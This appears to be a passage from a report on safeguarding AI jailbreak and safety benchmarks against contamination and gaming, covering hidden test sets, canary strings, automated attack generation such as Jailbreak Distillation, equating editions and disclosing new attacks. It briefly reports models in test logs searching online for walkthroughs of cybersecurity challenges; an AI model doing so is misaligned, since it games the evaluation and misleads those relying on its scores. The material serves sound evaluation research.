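The alternative is for the developer to submit its model to whoever holds the test. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme in which outside organisations supply private datasets and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST describes itself as a neutral third party in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), and promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. The developer learns its model's score but has no log of the prompts.

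AITE's setup would suit a hidden manipulation test well, but AITE doesn't offer one yet. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three image-based tasks, on quantum devices, human genetic variants and public-safety events. A submitted model also comes without the filters and instructions of its chat service, so a result from NIST's computers wouldn't settle a claim about that service.

### Canary strings, encrypted files and licences

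A team that publishes some of its items can still try to keep them out of training data. The usual method is to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. Afterwards, anyone can ask a model to complete the string. If it succeeds, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it.

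BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings in 2022. The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced them, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's public statements had strongly implied that it filters out training data containing canary strings, and the post doesn't explain how the string reached Opus 4.5. The insider-trading scenario that Henselmans and Libert tested also carried a canary string, but they suspect that newer models trained on the scenario anyway.

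Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this is the stronger method because it also finds copies without the string. According to the post, however, text matching misses benchmarks that Google didn't think to include, online discussions of the answers, and transcripts of models working through the problems. For multi-turn tests, the transcripts are the most important gap, because an adaptive attacker writes a new conversation every time and there is no fixed text to match. If someone publishes the transcripts, a canary string at the top of the file may be the only way to identify them. It makes sense to use both methods, and the commenter agrees.

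A model can reproduce a canary string without having seen the test items. People have copied BIG-bench's string into other benchmarks and blog posts, so a model could have learned it from any of them. A separate string for each benchmark is more informative, and a separate one for each part of a benchmark is better still. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public repository and on every private item. If a model reproduces it, that is evidence of a leak of the private items only if the developer never had access to the repository, which is hard to establish for a public website. Using a different string for the private items would avoid this problem.

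*AgentFairBench* does have a useful method for spotting imperfect copies. A program first looks for the exact string, ignoring capitals and differences in spacing. It then slides a window along the model's output and calculates

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer string).

For a 28-character string with two wrong characters, the similarity is 1 − 2/28, or about 0.93.

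Canary strings don't protect the logs of a test run. The team can't put the string in its messages, because it would reveal the test to any model that recognised it. The provider's logs therefore contain the attacks without the label meant to keep them out of training data.

Encrypting the published file keeps out crawlers that copy text without trying to decode it. Researchers can still use the test if the password is on the same page. But this protection lasts only until somebody posts a decrypted copy, and an AI agent with web access may be able to find the password and open the file. Hamin and Edelman reviewed old test logs at CAISI and found that models had searched the internet for walkthroughs of cybersecurity challenges.

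A licence that forbids training works only if developers read it and choose to comply, or if somebody can prove that they didn't. It also has to stay attached to the items. Chang and colleagues found benchmark prompts in a public training mix whose labels didn't reliably identify them, and a developer who downloads such a mix may never see the original licence. Some benchmarks don't forbid training. AILuminate's demonstration prompts, for example, have a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with attribution.

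### How a hidden set wears out

Developers can adapt to a hidden set without seeing a single item, because they learn something about it from every score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden test with 200 goals. All 20 have a true ASR of 20%, but chance typically moves each measured result by about 3 points in either direction. If those errors are independent, the best version will have a measured ASR of about 15%, and the developer can report this as an improvement even though no version is safer than the others.

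Something similar reportedly happened on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result. The prompts came from users and kept changing, but Meta could benefit from picking the best result without knowing the prompts in advance.

Using each score to decide which changes to keep can distort the measured ASR more than picking the best score from a set of finished versions. Suppose that a developer tests 20 small changes in turn, none of which affects the true ASR. By luck, each raises or lowers the measured ASR by one percentage point, and the developer keeps only the ten or so that lower it. If their effects add up, the measured ASR falls from 20% to about 10% while the true ASR stays at 20%.

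The classical result on reusing a held-out set puts a limit on this effect. For one model chosen in advance and tested on n randomly selected goals, the chance that the measured ASR is wrong by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For N models, the chance that at least one is wrong by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √[ln(40N) / (2n)].

With 200 goals and 20 models chosen in advance, t is 13 points. If the developer designs each model after seeing the earlier scores, N must count every model the developer might have submitted had the scores been different. With r possible results per submission and k submissions, there are at most rᵏ such models. The limit t then grows roughly with the square root of k, so four times as many submissions can double the error.

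| Feedback after each submission | Largest error with 3 submissions | Largest error with 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of failures, from 0 to 200 | 22 points | 52 points |
| One of five grades | 15 points | 30 points |
| Pass or fail | 12 points | 21 points |

These are worst cases with 95% confidence, and a developer who is honestly trying to improve the model will probably stay far below them. But the table shows why limiting submissions and giving coarse scores both help. A larger hidden set also helps. With 12,000 independent items, as many as AILuminate's official set has for one language, 20 submissions and five grades give a limit of about 4 points instead of 30. The drawback of coarse grades is that a developer who reduces the ASR from 20% to 16% may see no change.

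Benchmark designers can also keep a reserve set that no developer receives scores on during development. MLCommons has reserve prompts for AILuminate. Kaggle does the same in its machine-learning competitions, giving entrants feedback on one set of data and deciding the final ranking on another. If a model does much better on the set with regular feedback than on an equally hard reserve, the developer has probably adapted to the first set.

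The team can also hide how much each part of the test counts. Truong and colleagues describe a model from economics in which an organisation announces two possible sets of weights for its performance measures and picks one at random. People have to work on all the measures because they can't tell which will count most. A benchmark team could similarly announce two possible mixtures of context shifts, though developers would need to see the chosen weights afterwards to understand their scores.

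The team can also overfit to its own test by adjusting the attacker or the judge until the results look right. The Network recommends separate items for exploring, tuning and final testing, with 20% to 30% typically reserved for the final test. Reserving 25% of a 200-goal benchmark would leave only 50 goals for the final test, and an ASR of 20% would then have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb, and here it would be better to write a few dozen extra goals for tuning and keep all 200 for the final test.

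### Objections to secrecy

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in hidden test items. If a hidden item wrongly treats the clinic manager's request for a blank template as a forgery, every model that helps will lose a point, and no reader will know why. The practice set gives a fair estimate of how common such mistakes are if the team divided the items between the two sets at random. For example, if reviewers find faults in 20 of 400 practice items, about 3% to 7% of the hidden items are probably faulty too. But this doesn't show which ones, so somebody independent still has to audit the hidden set.

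Conflicts of interest are harder to address. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI supplies training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks, so its customers may train on tasks that resemble the test even if no item leaks. At MLCommons, employees of Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, which develop AI models themselves, helped write the jailbreak benchmark. Involving many competitors may discourage any one of them from seeking an unfair advantage, but it doesn't protect against choices that suit them all, such as leaving out a kind of attack that every model fails. A public body like NIST has no product in the ranking, but where no such body offers the test, the team should at least publish its funding and its members' employers, and keep anyone who works for a developer away from the hidden items.

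Secrecy also favours large organisations. A university group can download and run an open benchmark, but it may have no way to take part in a private one. MLCommons says that no academic benchmark has approved testing channels like its own, and gives this as a reason why large-scale testing needs an independent institution. That is a fair argument, but it also means that small groups depend on the institution for access. The open demonstration set lets them study the method but not check a published grade. NIST's programme is open to anyone who accepts its rules, but its first phase will take only a very limited number of outside tests and models.

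Supporters of full openness would rather publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding new items. That gives small groups the same access as large ones, but somebody has to keep paying for new items, and each one stays uncontaminated only until the next models train on it. For a multi-turn benchmark, a reasonable compromise is to let qualified outside researchers examine the hidden conversations under supervision on the team's own computers, where they could look for faulty items and rejudge the transcripts without taking a copy away.

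## Replacing test items over time

Hidden items last longer than published ones, but a team will eventually have to replace some of both. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons a fixed safety test becomes outdated: developers fix the weaknesses it exposes, its items leak into fine-tuning data, and attackers find new methods.

A leak is the clearest reason to replace an item. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) proposes tracking each exam question across sittings and comparing its results with those on new questions. A benchmark team can do the same across successive models. If new models suddenly all refuse to forge a doctor's note, but still fail on unused items that were equally hard for older models, that item may well have leaked.

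Scores can also get too close to the limit to distinguish models. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that average accuracy on widely used safety tests has reached 97.5% in one collection and at least 99% in another. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 2% of the 200 goals. If the results are independent, the 95% margin on the difference is 2.4 points, and the team would need more than 1,100 goals to reduce it to 1 point.

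An item that every model refuses is still worth keeping, because a future model might fail on it. The team can move it to a separate set that it runs on each new model but leaves out of the ranking.

Finally, the harms themselves change. If employers started checking sick leave in an online register, a forged paper note would be a poor test of fraud. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) updated a 2024 benchmark with 314 risk categories in a similar way. A program searched recent laws and official guidance for harms missing from the old list, which led to 21 new categories, including the theft of a model's weights.

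San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that replacing part of a benchmark may be enough when items have leaked or the mix of items is unbalanced. If the task itself has become irrelevant, they would usually retire the whole benchmark.

### What each kind of replacement can escape

| Replacement | Example | What it can escape | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
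| Reworded item | The same forged doctor's note, requested in different words | Memory of the exact wording | Direct contamination, because the goal and the right response are the same |
| New item from the same template | A forged landlord's reference, requested through the same steps | Direct contamination | Distributional contamination, and derivative contamination if the template is public |
| New kind of attack | A forged reference, sought by a method that no earlier edition used | Distributional contamination from earlier editions | Derivative contamination, if the method comes from published work |

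Rewording test items takes the least work but gives the least protection against contamination. In Singh's experiment with leaked programming answers, nearly all of the gain remained after paraphrasing in one case. Deniz and colleagues criticise two toolkits that renew safety tests by changing the question format, adjusting sentence length and paraphrasing, because none of these steps changes what the question tests.

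Adding a new kind of attack gives the most protection against contamination, but it also changes the test, so the attack success rate (ASR) may rise even if the model is no weaker than before. It makes sense to report results for the new attack separately at first, so that readers can still compare the other results with the previous edition.

### Jailbreak Distillation

Writing new items by hand for every edition is slow. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated most of the work:

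1. They took 200 harmful goals from HarmBench.
2. Existing attack programs turned each goal into candidate prompts, using four small open models, called development models, to work against. Four of the programs write single messages and four write conversations.
3. A selection rule chose 500 candidates according to how many development models each one worked on.
4. They tested the chosen prompts on ten models that had played no part in the selection, and one version on 13.

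To make a new edition, they rerun the process with new attacks, new development models or a different random start.

They compared three selection rules with random choice. RankBySuccess takes the prompts that work on the most development models. BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn and takes the best remaining prompt for each. CombinedSelection takes the best prompt for every goal, then fills the remaining places by success alone. In the table, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that worked, averaged over the ten models. The ten models form 45 pairs. A pair counts as separated if the 95% intervals of the two ASRs don't overlap.

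| Selection rule | ASR, single messages | Pairs separated | ASR, conversations | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 | 46.0% | 31 |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% | 32 |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 38 | 64.0% | 28 |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 34 | 78.1% | 36 |

HarmBench had an ASR of 18.4% and separated 34 pairs of models. For single messages, RankBySuccess raised the ASR more than fourfold but separated slightly fewer pairs. When most prompts work on most models, the scores bunch near the top, which is no better for ranking than bunching near zero. Zhang and colleagues write that BestPerGoal separates models best, but random choice did slightly better for single messages, and BestPerGoal did worst for conversations.

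RankBySuccess also dropped 45 of the 200 goals from the single-message version. A goal such as the forged note could disappear from a benchmark only because the development models were good at refusing it. Like MultiBreak's generation cycle, this selection raises the ASR by design.

Choosing prompts that work on a few models might make related models look less safe than they are. To test for this bias, the benchmark was rebuilt without the two Llama development models, and then without the Gemma one, and two related models were checked each time. The four attack success rates fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and one model moved up one place in the ranking. All four drops are consistent with such a bias, but each is smaller than the margin of error on a single result with 500 prompts.

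The rankings also stayed fairly stable when the benchmark was rebuilt without any of the original prompts, with only 4 of the 45 pairs changing order. Deniz and colleagues found much the same with their own generator. Over three runs, the average rank correlation was about 0.93 for harmful requests and 0.85 for harmless ones. Replacing their small open development models with stronger commercial ones produced a ranking that correlated at 0.928 with the original.

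The evidence for conversations is thinner because Zhang and colleagues used only single messages to test whether the rankings were stable. As in SafeDialBench, their conversations include replies written by other models. They checked one attack method and found that it was not notably more effective against the model that had written the replies. Their benchmark has no harmless twins, so a team would have to generate those too.

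### Public generators

The attack programs and goals used in Jailbreak Distillation are public. Naphade publishes the generator and the finished prompts. A developer could run a public generator many times, pair the output with refusals and train on the result. The next edition could then suffer from distributional contamination before anyone had seen its items. Keeping the generator's random seed secret would stop the developer from producing the exact items in advance, but not from learning their style.

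Some generators produce more predictable test items than others. Jailbreak Distillation, as tested, starts from a fixed list of goals. Deniz and colleagues base their harmful requests on a database of real AI incidents, so new incidents can supply new content. Naphade's generator can add categories as governments pass laws, but it has only one attack technique so far, and half of the prompts in the evaluation use it.

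Neither *Jailbreak Distillation* nor *AIR-BENCH Live* tests whether training on a generator's output raises scores on its next edition. A team could check this by adapting the deliberate-leak test described earlier. They would train one copy of an open model to refuse the generator's earlier prompts and a second copy on unrelated refusals, then test both on the generator's next edition and on conversations written by people. If the first copy does better than the second only on the next edition, the generator is too predictable. If it does better on both sets and still helps with the harmless twins, the training has probably made the model more robust, and the higher score is valid.

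A team can also publish most of its generator and withhold an important part, such as some of the goals or one of the attack methods.

### Comparing scores across editions

Two editions of a test are rarely equally hard. The same score on two different sets of items can represent different levels of ability (*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, 2025). Exam boards deal with this by including anchor items, which appear unchanged in both editions. A benchmark team can also rerun unchanged open-weight models on the new edition.

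Suppose that a company's chatbot fails on 10% of the goals in the first edition. A year and several updates later, it fails on 16% of the goals in the second. The team also runs three unchanged reference models on both editions, with the same attacker, attempt budget and judge (the numbers are invented):

| | First edition | Second edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 6% | 9% | +3 points |
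| Reference model B | 12% | 17% | +5 points |
| Reference model C | 21% | 28% | +7 points |
| Company's chatbot | 10% | 16% | +6 points |

As in the excess-gap calculation, the reference models show how much harder the new items are, here by 5 points on average. That leaves

(16 − 10) − 5 = 1 point

for a change in the chatbot. Most of the apparent decline comes from the harder test.

Subtracting the average is a little crude, because the reference models with higher failure rates also rose by more points. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, handles this by working with odds:

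odds of failing = difficulty of the item / resistance of the model.

The three reference models' odds of failure rose by factors of 1.55, 1.50 and 1.46, or about 1.5. Multiplying the chatbot's first-edition odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, a failure rate of 14.3%, which leaves 1.7 points of its 6-point rise unexplained. Applying the formula to averages over many goals is an approximation, but both methods attribute most of the rise to the test. With 200 independent goals in each edition, the margin of error on the rise is about 7 points even if the reference figures are exact, so neither remainder is evidence that the chatbot got worse.

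Anchor items, which appear in both editions, give a second estimate. If 60 of the 200 goals are anchors and the chatbot fails on 6 of them each time, it has probably not changed much, though with so few anchors the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Anchors of medium difficulty are the most useful, because nearly every model passes the easy ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only items that are informative for a panel of reference models. Because later models may fall outside the panel's range, it generates new items for them. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, use fixed anchors to add new datasets to ability benchmarks. They estimate the difficulty of the new items while holding the earlier estimates constant.

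The choice of reference models can greatly affect the estimated change in difficulty between editions. Naphade ran 14 models on English prompts from the 2024 and 2026 editions with the same judge, scoring each response from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. The average score fell by 0.06, but changes for individual models ranged from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.20. Scores fell by 0.02 each for GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by an average of 0.18 for Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek R1. Using only the second group as references would make the estimated change about nine times as large as using only the first.

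Two of the 14 models scored 1.00 on both editions because a filter blocked every prompt in the new edition before it reached them. Their scores don't measure how much harder the prompts became, and leaving them out raises the average loss to 0.07. Kimi K2 fell from fourth place to ninth. It may have been trained on the 2024 prompts, or it may be worse at handling the new style, but this comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

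None of these corrections works if the two editions measure different things. Deniz and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.016) between an older safety ranking and the ranking from their new items. The older score averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and two tests for harmful language in their output. Using only the refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.670.

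### When the anchors have leaked

Suppose two editions are equally hard and a model would normally fail on 10% of the items in each. The model's developer has trained it on the anchors, so it fails on only 4% of those. A team that relied on the anchors alone would conclude that the new items are 6 points harder and would adjust the model's failure rate on them from 10% to 4%. The leak would then improve the model's score even on items it had never seen.

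Other models can benefit too if the team uses the same correction for all of them. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, simulated this problem for human exams and found that cheating raised the adjusted scores of the whole group that took the compromised exam.

*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes the circular problem this creates. An exam board can compare two exams only if the anchors haven't leaked, but it needs that comparison to find out whether they have. One solution is to assume that this year's candidates are about as able as last year's. That assumption is true for unchanged reference models, so the team can run the excess-gap check with the anchors as the published items and the new items as the fresh set.

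The Duolingo English Test, which constantly adds new questions, screens its anchors before comparing one period with another. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) calculate a provisional conversion between the two periods, remove the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and recalculate, up to five times. This works well if only a few anchors have changed. If most of them have leaked, the conversion will fit the leaked ones, and the screening may remove the clean ones.

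Removing anchors can also leave the remaining set unbalanced. *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve* (Li, 2012) raises this problem for exams that mix question types. In the 200-goal benchmark, removing a few leaked forgery items could leave no anchors about fraud. The team should therefore keep most anchors hidden and include spares for each topic in its reserve set.

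### Schedules and retirement rules

*LiveBench* (2024), a capability benchmark, is an early example of replacing questions on a schedule. Each update replaced a sixth of the questions on average, so the whole test changed in about six months. New questions stayed private for a month, and the oldest and easiest tasks were replaced first.

On this schedule, the 200-goal benchmark would have to replace a sixth of its goals, or about 33, every month. If each took 11 hours to write and review, like the reasoning problems in *GIM*, a monthly update would take about 360 hours, or roughly two people working full time. After six updates, the first and latest editions might have no goals in common. The team would then have to compare them through the editions in between, and each comparison would add some error. Always replacing the easiest items would also gradually turn the benchmark into a collection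 of attacks that work. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) raises similar concerns about maintenance costs and "moving the goal posts".

Replacing only part of a test takes less work, and the items that stay can serve as anchors. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) replaced the worst 20% and then the worst 50% of items in existing safety tests for models that process images. Replacing half improved every quality measure the paper used.

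Some plans for renewing safety benchmarks are much vaguer than LiveBench's. Cao and colleagues say they will expand SafeDialBench every year with new attack methods and track its versions. Naphade designed AIR-BENCH Live to run regularly with little human review, but gives no interval, cost or rule for retiring items.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers. One updated his benchmark regularly and estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media can't represent the whole field, but their reasons for not updating are believable. Updates take time and money, and one developer gave up on his plans partly because he didn't know whether anyone was using his benchmark.

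*EvalSafetyGap* recommends combining stable anchors with new hidden items, dated releases and periodic human checks. For the 200-goal benchmark, that could mean one new edition a year, with 60 hidden anchors and about 50 new goals. The team should write its retirement rules before it sees the results, or it could be tempted to drop items that a favoured model fails. It might retire an item when it finds a copy in training data, when reviewers discover a mistake, or when the harm is out of date. It should retire the item's harmless twin at the same time so that the two halves of the test still match.

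San Joaquin and colleagues recommend publishing a notice that explains why the items are being retired, which version is affected, what to use instead and how to interpret earlier results. If the doctor's note conversation leaked in March, for example, the notice should include the leak and its date. Results for models that finished training before March would remain valid, but evaluators would need to check later models' refusals of that item against their responses to new items.

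## Maintaining a shared test suite

The team that built the 200-goal benchmark will probably move on to other work within a few years. If people still rely on the benchmark then, someone will have to repair and update it. Many projects call their safety tests community-maintained, but the work involved depends on what the community shares.

A dataset is a list of test items, such as the 200 goals and their harmless twins. Its maintainers correct faulty items and add new ones. A testing tool is a program that sends attacks to a model and checks the replies. Its maintainers have to update it when AI companies change how programmers connect to their models, or it stops working. A collection of runnable evaluations combines many datasets with the code, settings and judges needed to use them, and its maintainers look after tests that other people designed. A leaderboard ranks models, and its maintainers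 have to make sure all the results come from the same version of the test.

JailbreakBench is a dataset with an archive of attacks and a leaderboard, and HarmBench is a dataset with software for comparing attacks. Inspect Evals is a collection of runnable evaluations that began as a set of examples for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are testing tools. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares the tool to the network scanners that security staff use to look for weaknesses in computer systems.

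| Project | Maintainer | What outsiders can contribute | Multi-turn tests | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | The researchers who created it | Attack prompts for the archive | No | A fixed list of 100 harmful goals and a growing archive |
| HarmBench | The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Changes to the code | No, but other researchers use its goals in conversations | A fixed list of goals from 2024 |
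| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs, a non-profit | Links to new tests, and reports of faults | Depends on the test | A number for each release and a label for each test |
| garak | NVIDIA and volunteers | New tests and code | Yes | A number for each release |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | New attacks and code | Yes | A number for each release |

Inspect Evals was very active in late 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute releasing *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) on 25 September and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November. garak is also under active development, according to NVIDIA's *garak*, and Cankurt's *Garak* reports that version 0.15.0 had added a multi-turn attack by May 2026. Frequent releases matter more for tools and collections than for datasets. A list of harmful goals can still work well after years without an update, although many models may have trained on it by then.

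The same benchmark name can refer to different tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* catalogue lists StrongREJECT twice, once with 324 test items and once with 150. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks)* describes a test of eight models on 23 harmful goals, while the MHJ dataset that *MultiBreak* replayed has 537 conversations. Anyone who publishes a score should link to the exact version of the test used.

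### Checking contributions

The UK AI Security Institute set up Inspect Evals partly because separate organisations were building the same tests without reviewing one another's work. It launched in May 2024, accepted code from volunteers and grew to more than 120 evaluations. By then, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers could no longer keep so many tests compatible in a single package. Thorough checks on every submission also put contributors off, but without those checks users couldn't tell which tests were reliable.

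On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations and became a register. Authors now keep the code themselves, and the register links to one exact version of it. Each new entry goes through two checks. First, a program confirms that the code is public, that the specified version exists and that the evaluation's name isn't already registered. Then Anthropic's model Claude reads the code to check that the evaluation can run, that its description is accurate and that the code doesn't do anything dangerous, such as stealing passwords. Maintainers can overrule Claude's objections, and contributors can appeal.

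These checks don't cover whether a test measures what its authors claim. The project offers advice on validity and scoring, but contributors don't have to follow it. A test of forged documents could therefore enter the register with a judge that mislabels half the replies. This is a reasonable compromise if users understand that registration isn't an endorsement. The maintainers plan to show how well each test meets their quality standards.

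Changes to the older tests inside the package face stricter checks. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors to write automated tests for their changes and try the evaluation on a few items. A language model reviews the work first, and then a person does. Only approved contributors can submit code, but others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. For a benchmark with hidden items, the maintainers would have to keep those logs private.

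garak has a more conventional arrangement. An index by Ecosyste.ms lists a contribution guide and a code-owners file, which usually names the people who must review changes to each part of a program.

Maintainers have to reproduce a new attack, because code reviews can't establish that it works. If someone submits an attack that got the forged doctor's note from a chatbot, the maintainers need the full conversation, the chatbot's version and the attempt budget, including failed attempts. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, only about two in three attempts worked again, so one failed rerun proves little. If a genuine attack works that often and the reruns are independent, three reruns will all fail about 4% of the time.

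The maintainers should also try the attack on goals the submitter hasn't seen, because it may work only on the goal the submitter used to develop it. Someone needs to read the apparent successes too, because a submitter who tries hundreds of attacks and sends in the best one may have found a mistake by the judge instead of a weakness in the model.

### Versions and old scores

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a label such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect the scores, for example a bug fix, a new prompt or a different scoring rule. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently, perhaps because a setting was renamed. Scores from versions 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

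Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates this with MLE-Bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions. The February 2026 update from version 3-A to 4-B raised the time limit for each item to six minutes, among other changes. A model tested after the update could do better than an older one just because it had more time. The equivalent change in the 200-goal benchmark would be letting the attacker send 12 messages instead of 10.

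A team can restore the comparison by running the older models on the new version or the new models on the old version. Both cost money, and the first is impossible if a company has withdrawn the older model. With the second, an old copy of the software may give different results if it connects to a commercial attacker or judge model that the provider has since changed. Open-weight attackers and judges avoid this problem as long as the team keeps the files.

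A team that has kept the result for every goal can make some corrections without new runs. Suppose reviewers discover that 5 of the 200 goals labeled harmful are acceptable requests. Models A and B each failed on 40 goals, so they tied at an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, but A's failures include all five faulty goals and B's include none. Removing those goals lowers A's ASR to 35/195, or 17.9%, and raises B's to 40/195, or 20.5%.

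If the judge is at fault, the team can rescore the stored conversations with a better judge. If the attacker or the attempt budget has to change, the team must run the models again, because the conversations would have been different. Either way, the old score should stay on record under its old label, with a note explaining the correction, so that anyone who cited it can still find it and see why it was replaced.

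The harmful goals and their harmless counterparts should share a version label. Inspect Evals does this for FORTRESS, a benchmark with one test of adversarial requests and another of benign ones. When either test changes, both get a new version. This makes it harder to accidentally combine an attack success rate from one version with a refusal rate from another.

Maintainers should also keep a clear record of the evaluations they retire. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats removing an evaluation as a major change to the whole package, along with changes that could break other people's software.

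Faulty items can survive in other datasets after the original maintainers remove them. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. Giving each goal a permanent identifier and a record of its source would help people who reuse the goals find out about corrections.

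### Releasing new attacks

After the maintainers reproduce an attack, they have to decide who can see it. They don't need to release everything at the same time.

| Release | What it includes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The harm tested, the ASR, the attempt budget and the judge's error rates | Readers need these to interpret the result |
| After a delay | Conversations that worked on current models | Developers get time to respond before the attack spreads |
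| Only to affected developers | Conversations that contain real help with serious harm | Publishing them would help criminals more than researchers |

JailbreakBench keeps an open archive so that anyone can check the results and test different defences against exactly the same attacks. These are also reasons to publish everything at once. Withholding an attack gives limited protection if other people can find it independently, and it leaves users unaware of a weakness that somebody may already be exploiting.

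The argument against publishing attacks is that people can use a working attack immediately, while a developer may need weeks to fix the model. Publication also lets developers train against the attack, which is one reason MLCommons keeps its own attacks private. A complete conversation reveals more of the method than a single prompt does.

JailbreakBench's policy makes sense for old attacks that developers already know about, but delaying publication seems better for new ones. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and that is a sensible starting point here. However, while a company can update its own chatbot, it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Waiting longer won't protect those copies, so the maintainers have to weigh how much the conversation would help someone misuse them.

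Private disclosure also affects the ranking. If only one developer receives the attack, it can train its next model on that attack and gain an advantage. The maintainers should send the attack to all affected developers on the same day, record the date and stop using those conversations to rank later models. They can still run the conversations separately to check whether the developers have fixed the weakness.

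### Who uses shared tests

This work is easier to justify if people use the tests. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 model releases, covering the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Only 16 reported any safety results, and 11 of those used undisclosed data. The releases used only 14 open safety datasets in total, six of them just once. The most popular, TruthfulQA, appeared in eight releases.

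Fourteen out of 144 datasets is about 10%, but this slightly understates how much the datasets were used. The review includes datasets published up to December 2024, and the latest ones came out too late to be used in a model released before July. Fourteen would be about 16% of the 85 datasets published by the end of 2023, which is still a small share.

These figures are now dated. The more recent review by Yu and colleagues covers 210 safety benchmarks, but it examines how they work, not how often developers use them, so it can't show whether the share has risen.

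Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that they often didn't know whether anyone was using their benchmarks. This was true even of two who had adapted or tried out their benchmarks with real clients. One had put his benchmark on a popular website for sharing datasets and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know if other companies had adopted it.

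The participants who worked in industry used red teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own safety evaluations instead of published benchmarks. Internal tests like these can follow changes in a product much more closely than a public benchmark can. However, outsiders rarely see them, so they can't replace public tests for checking a company's claims. One participant thought that companies often used published safety scores for publicity, and another worried that the scores could give developers a false sense of safety.

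Li and colleagues deliberately limited their interviews to changes in the real-world meaning of what a benchmark measures, but participants raised leakage anyway. One argued that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it with someone. Since the interviewers didn't ask everyone about leakage, we can't tell from the study how widely benchmark developers share that view. The participants had also worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and people who build jailbreak tests may have different experiences.

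Li and colleagues suggest that an organisation such as NIST could collect feedback on which benchmarks people use. The team with the 200 goals could start more simply, by having researchers request the full practice set. The team would then know who has it, and could ask them what they used it for and tell them about corrections. Download counts are a poor measure of benchmark use, because someone may download a dataset to train on it or never open it.

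### A disclosure form for each score

Even a well-maintained benchmark's scores can be hard to interpret if they are published without details about the test. Angulo and colleagues propose publishing each score with a four-field form. The first field lists the test strata, which are the groups of items whose results are reported separately. The second describes the elicitation budget, which covers the testing software and the number of attempts. In a manipulation test, this includes the number of attempts allowed to the attacker. The third lists the controls for each of the five types of contamination, and the fourth covers regeneration, or whether anyone can produce new items by the same method.

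Here is how the team might fill in the form for a commercial chatbot, using the invented results from the start of the 200-goal example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test strata | The attack worked on 6 of 200 goals as direct requests (95% interval 1% to 6%), 40 of 200 in conversation (15% to 26%) and 58 of 200 in conversation with a changed setting (23% to 36%). An attached file gives the results for the harmless twins and for each of the five context shifts. |
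| Elicitation budget | Version 2.1 of the team's software, with a named open-weight attacker. One conversation per goal, up to ten messages, no restarts. A goal counts as a failure if the judge finds one anywhere in the conversation. |
| Direct contamination | Unknown. The goals are private, but the chatbot's developer received them in an earlier test, and outsiders can't check its training data. |
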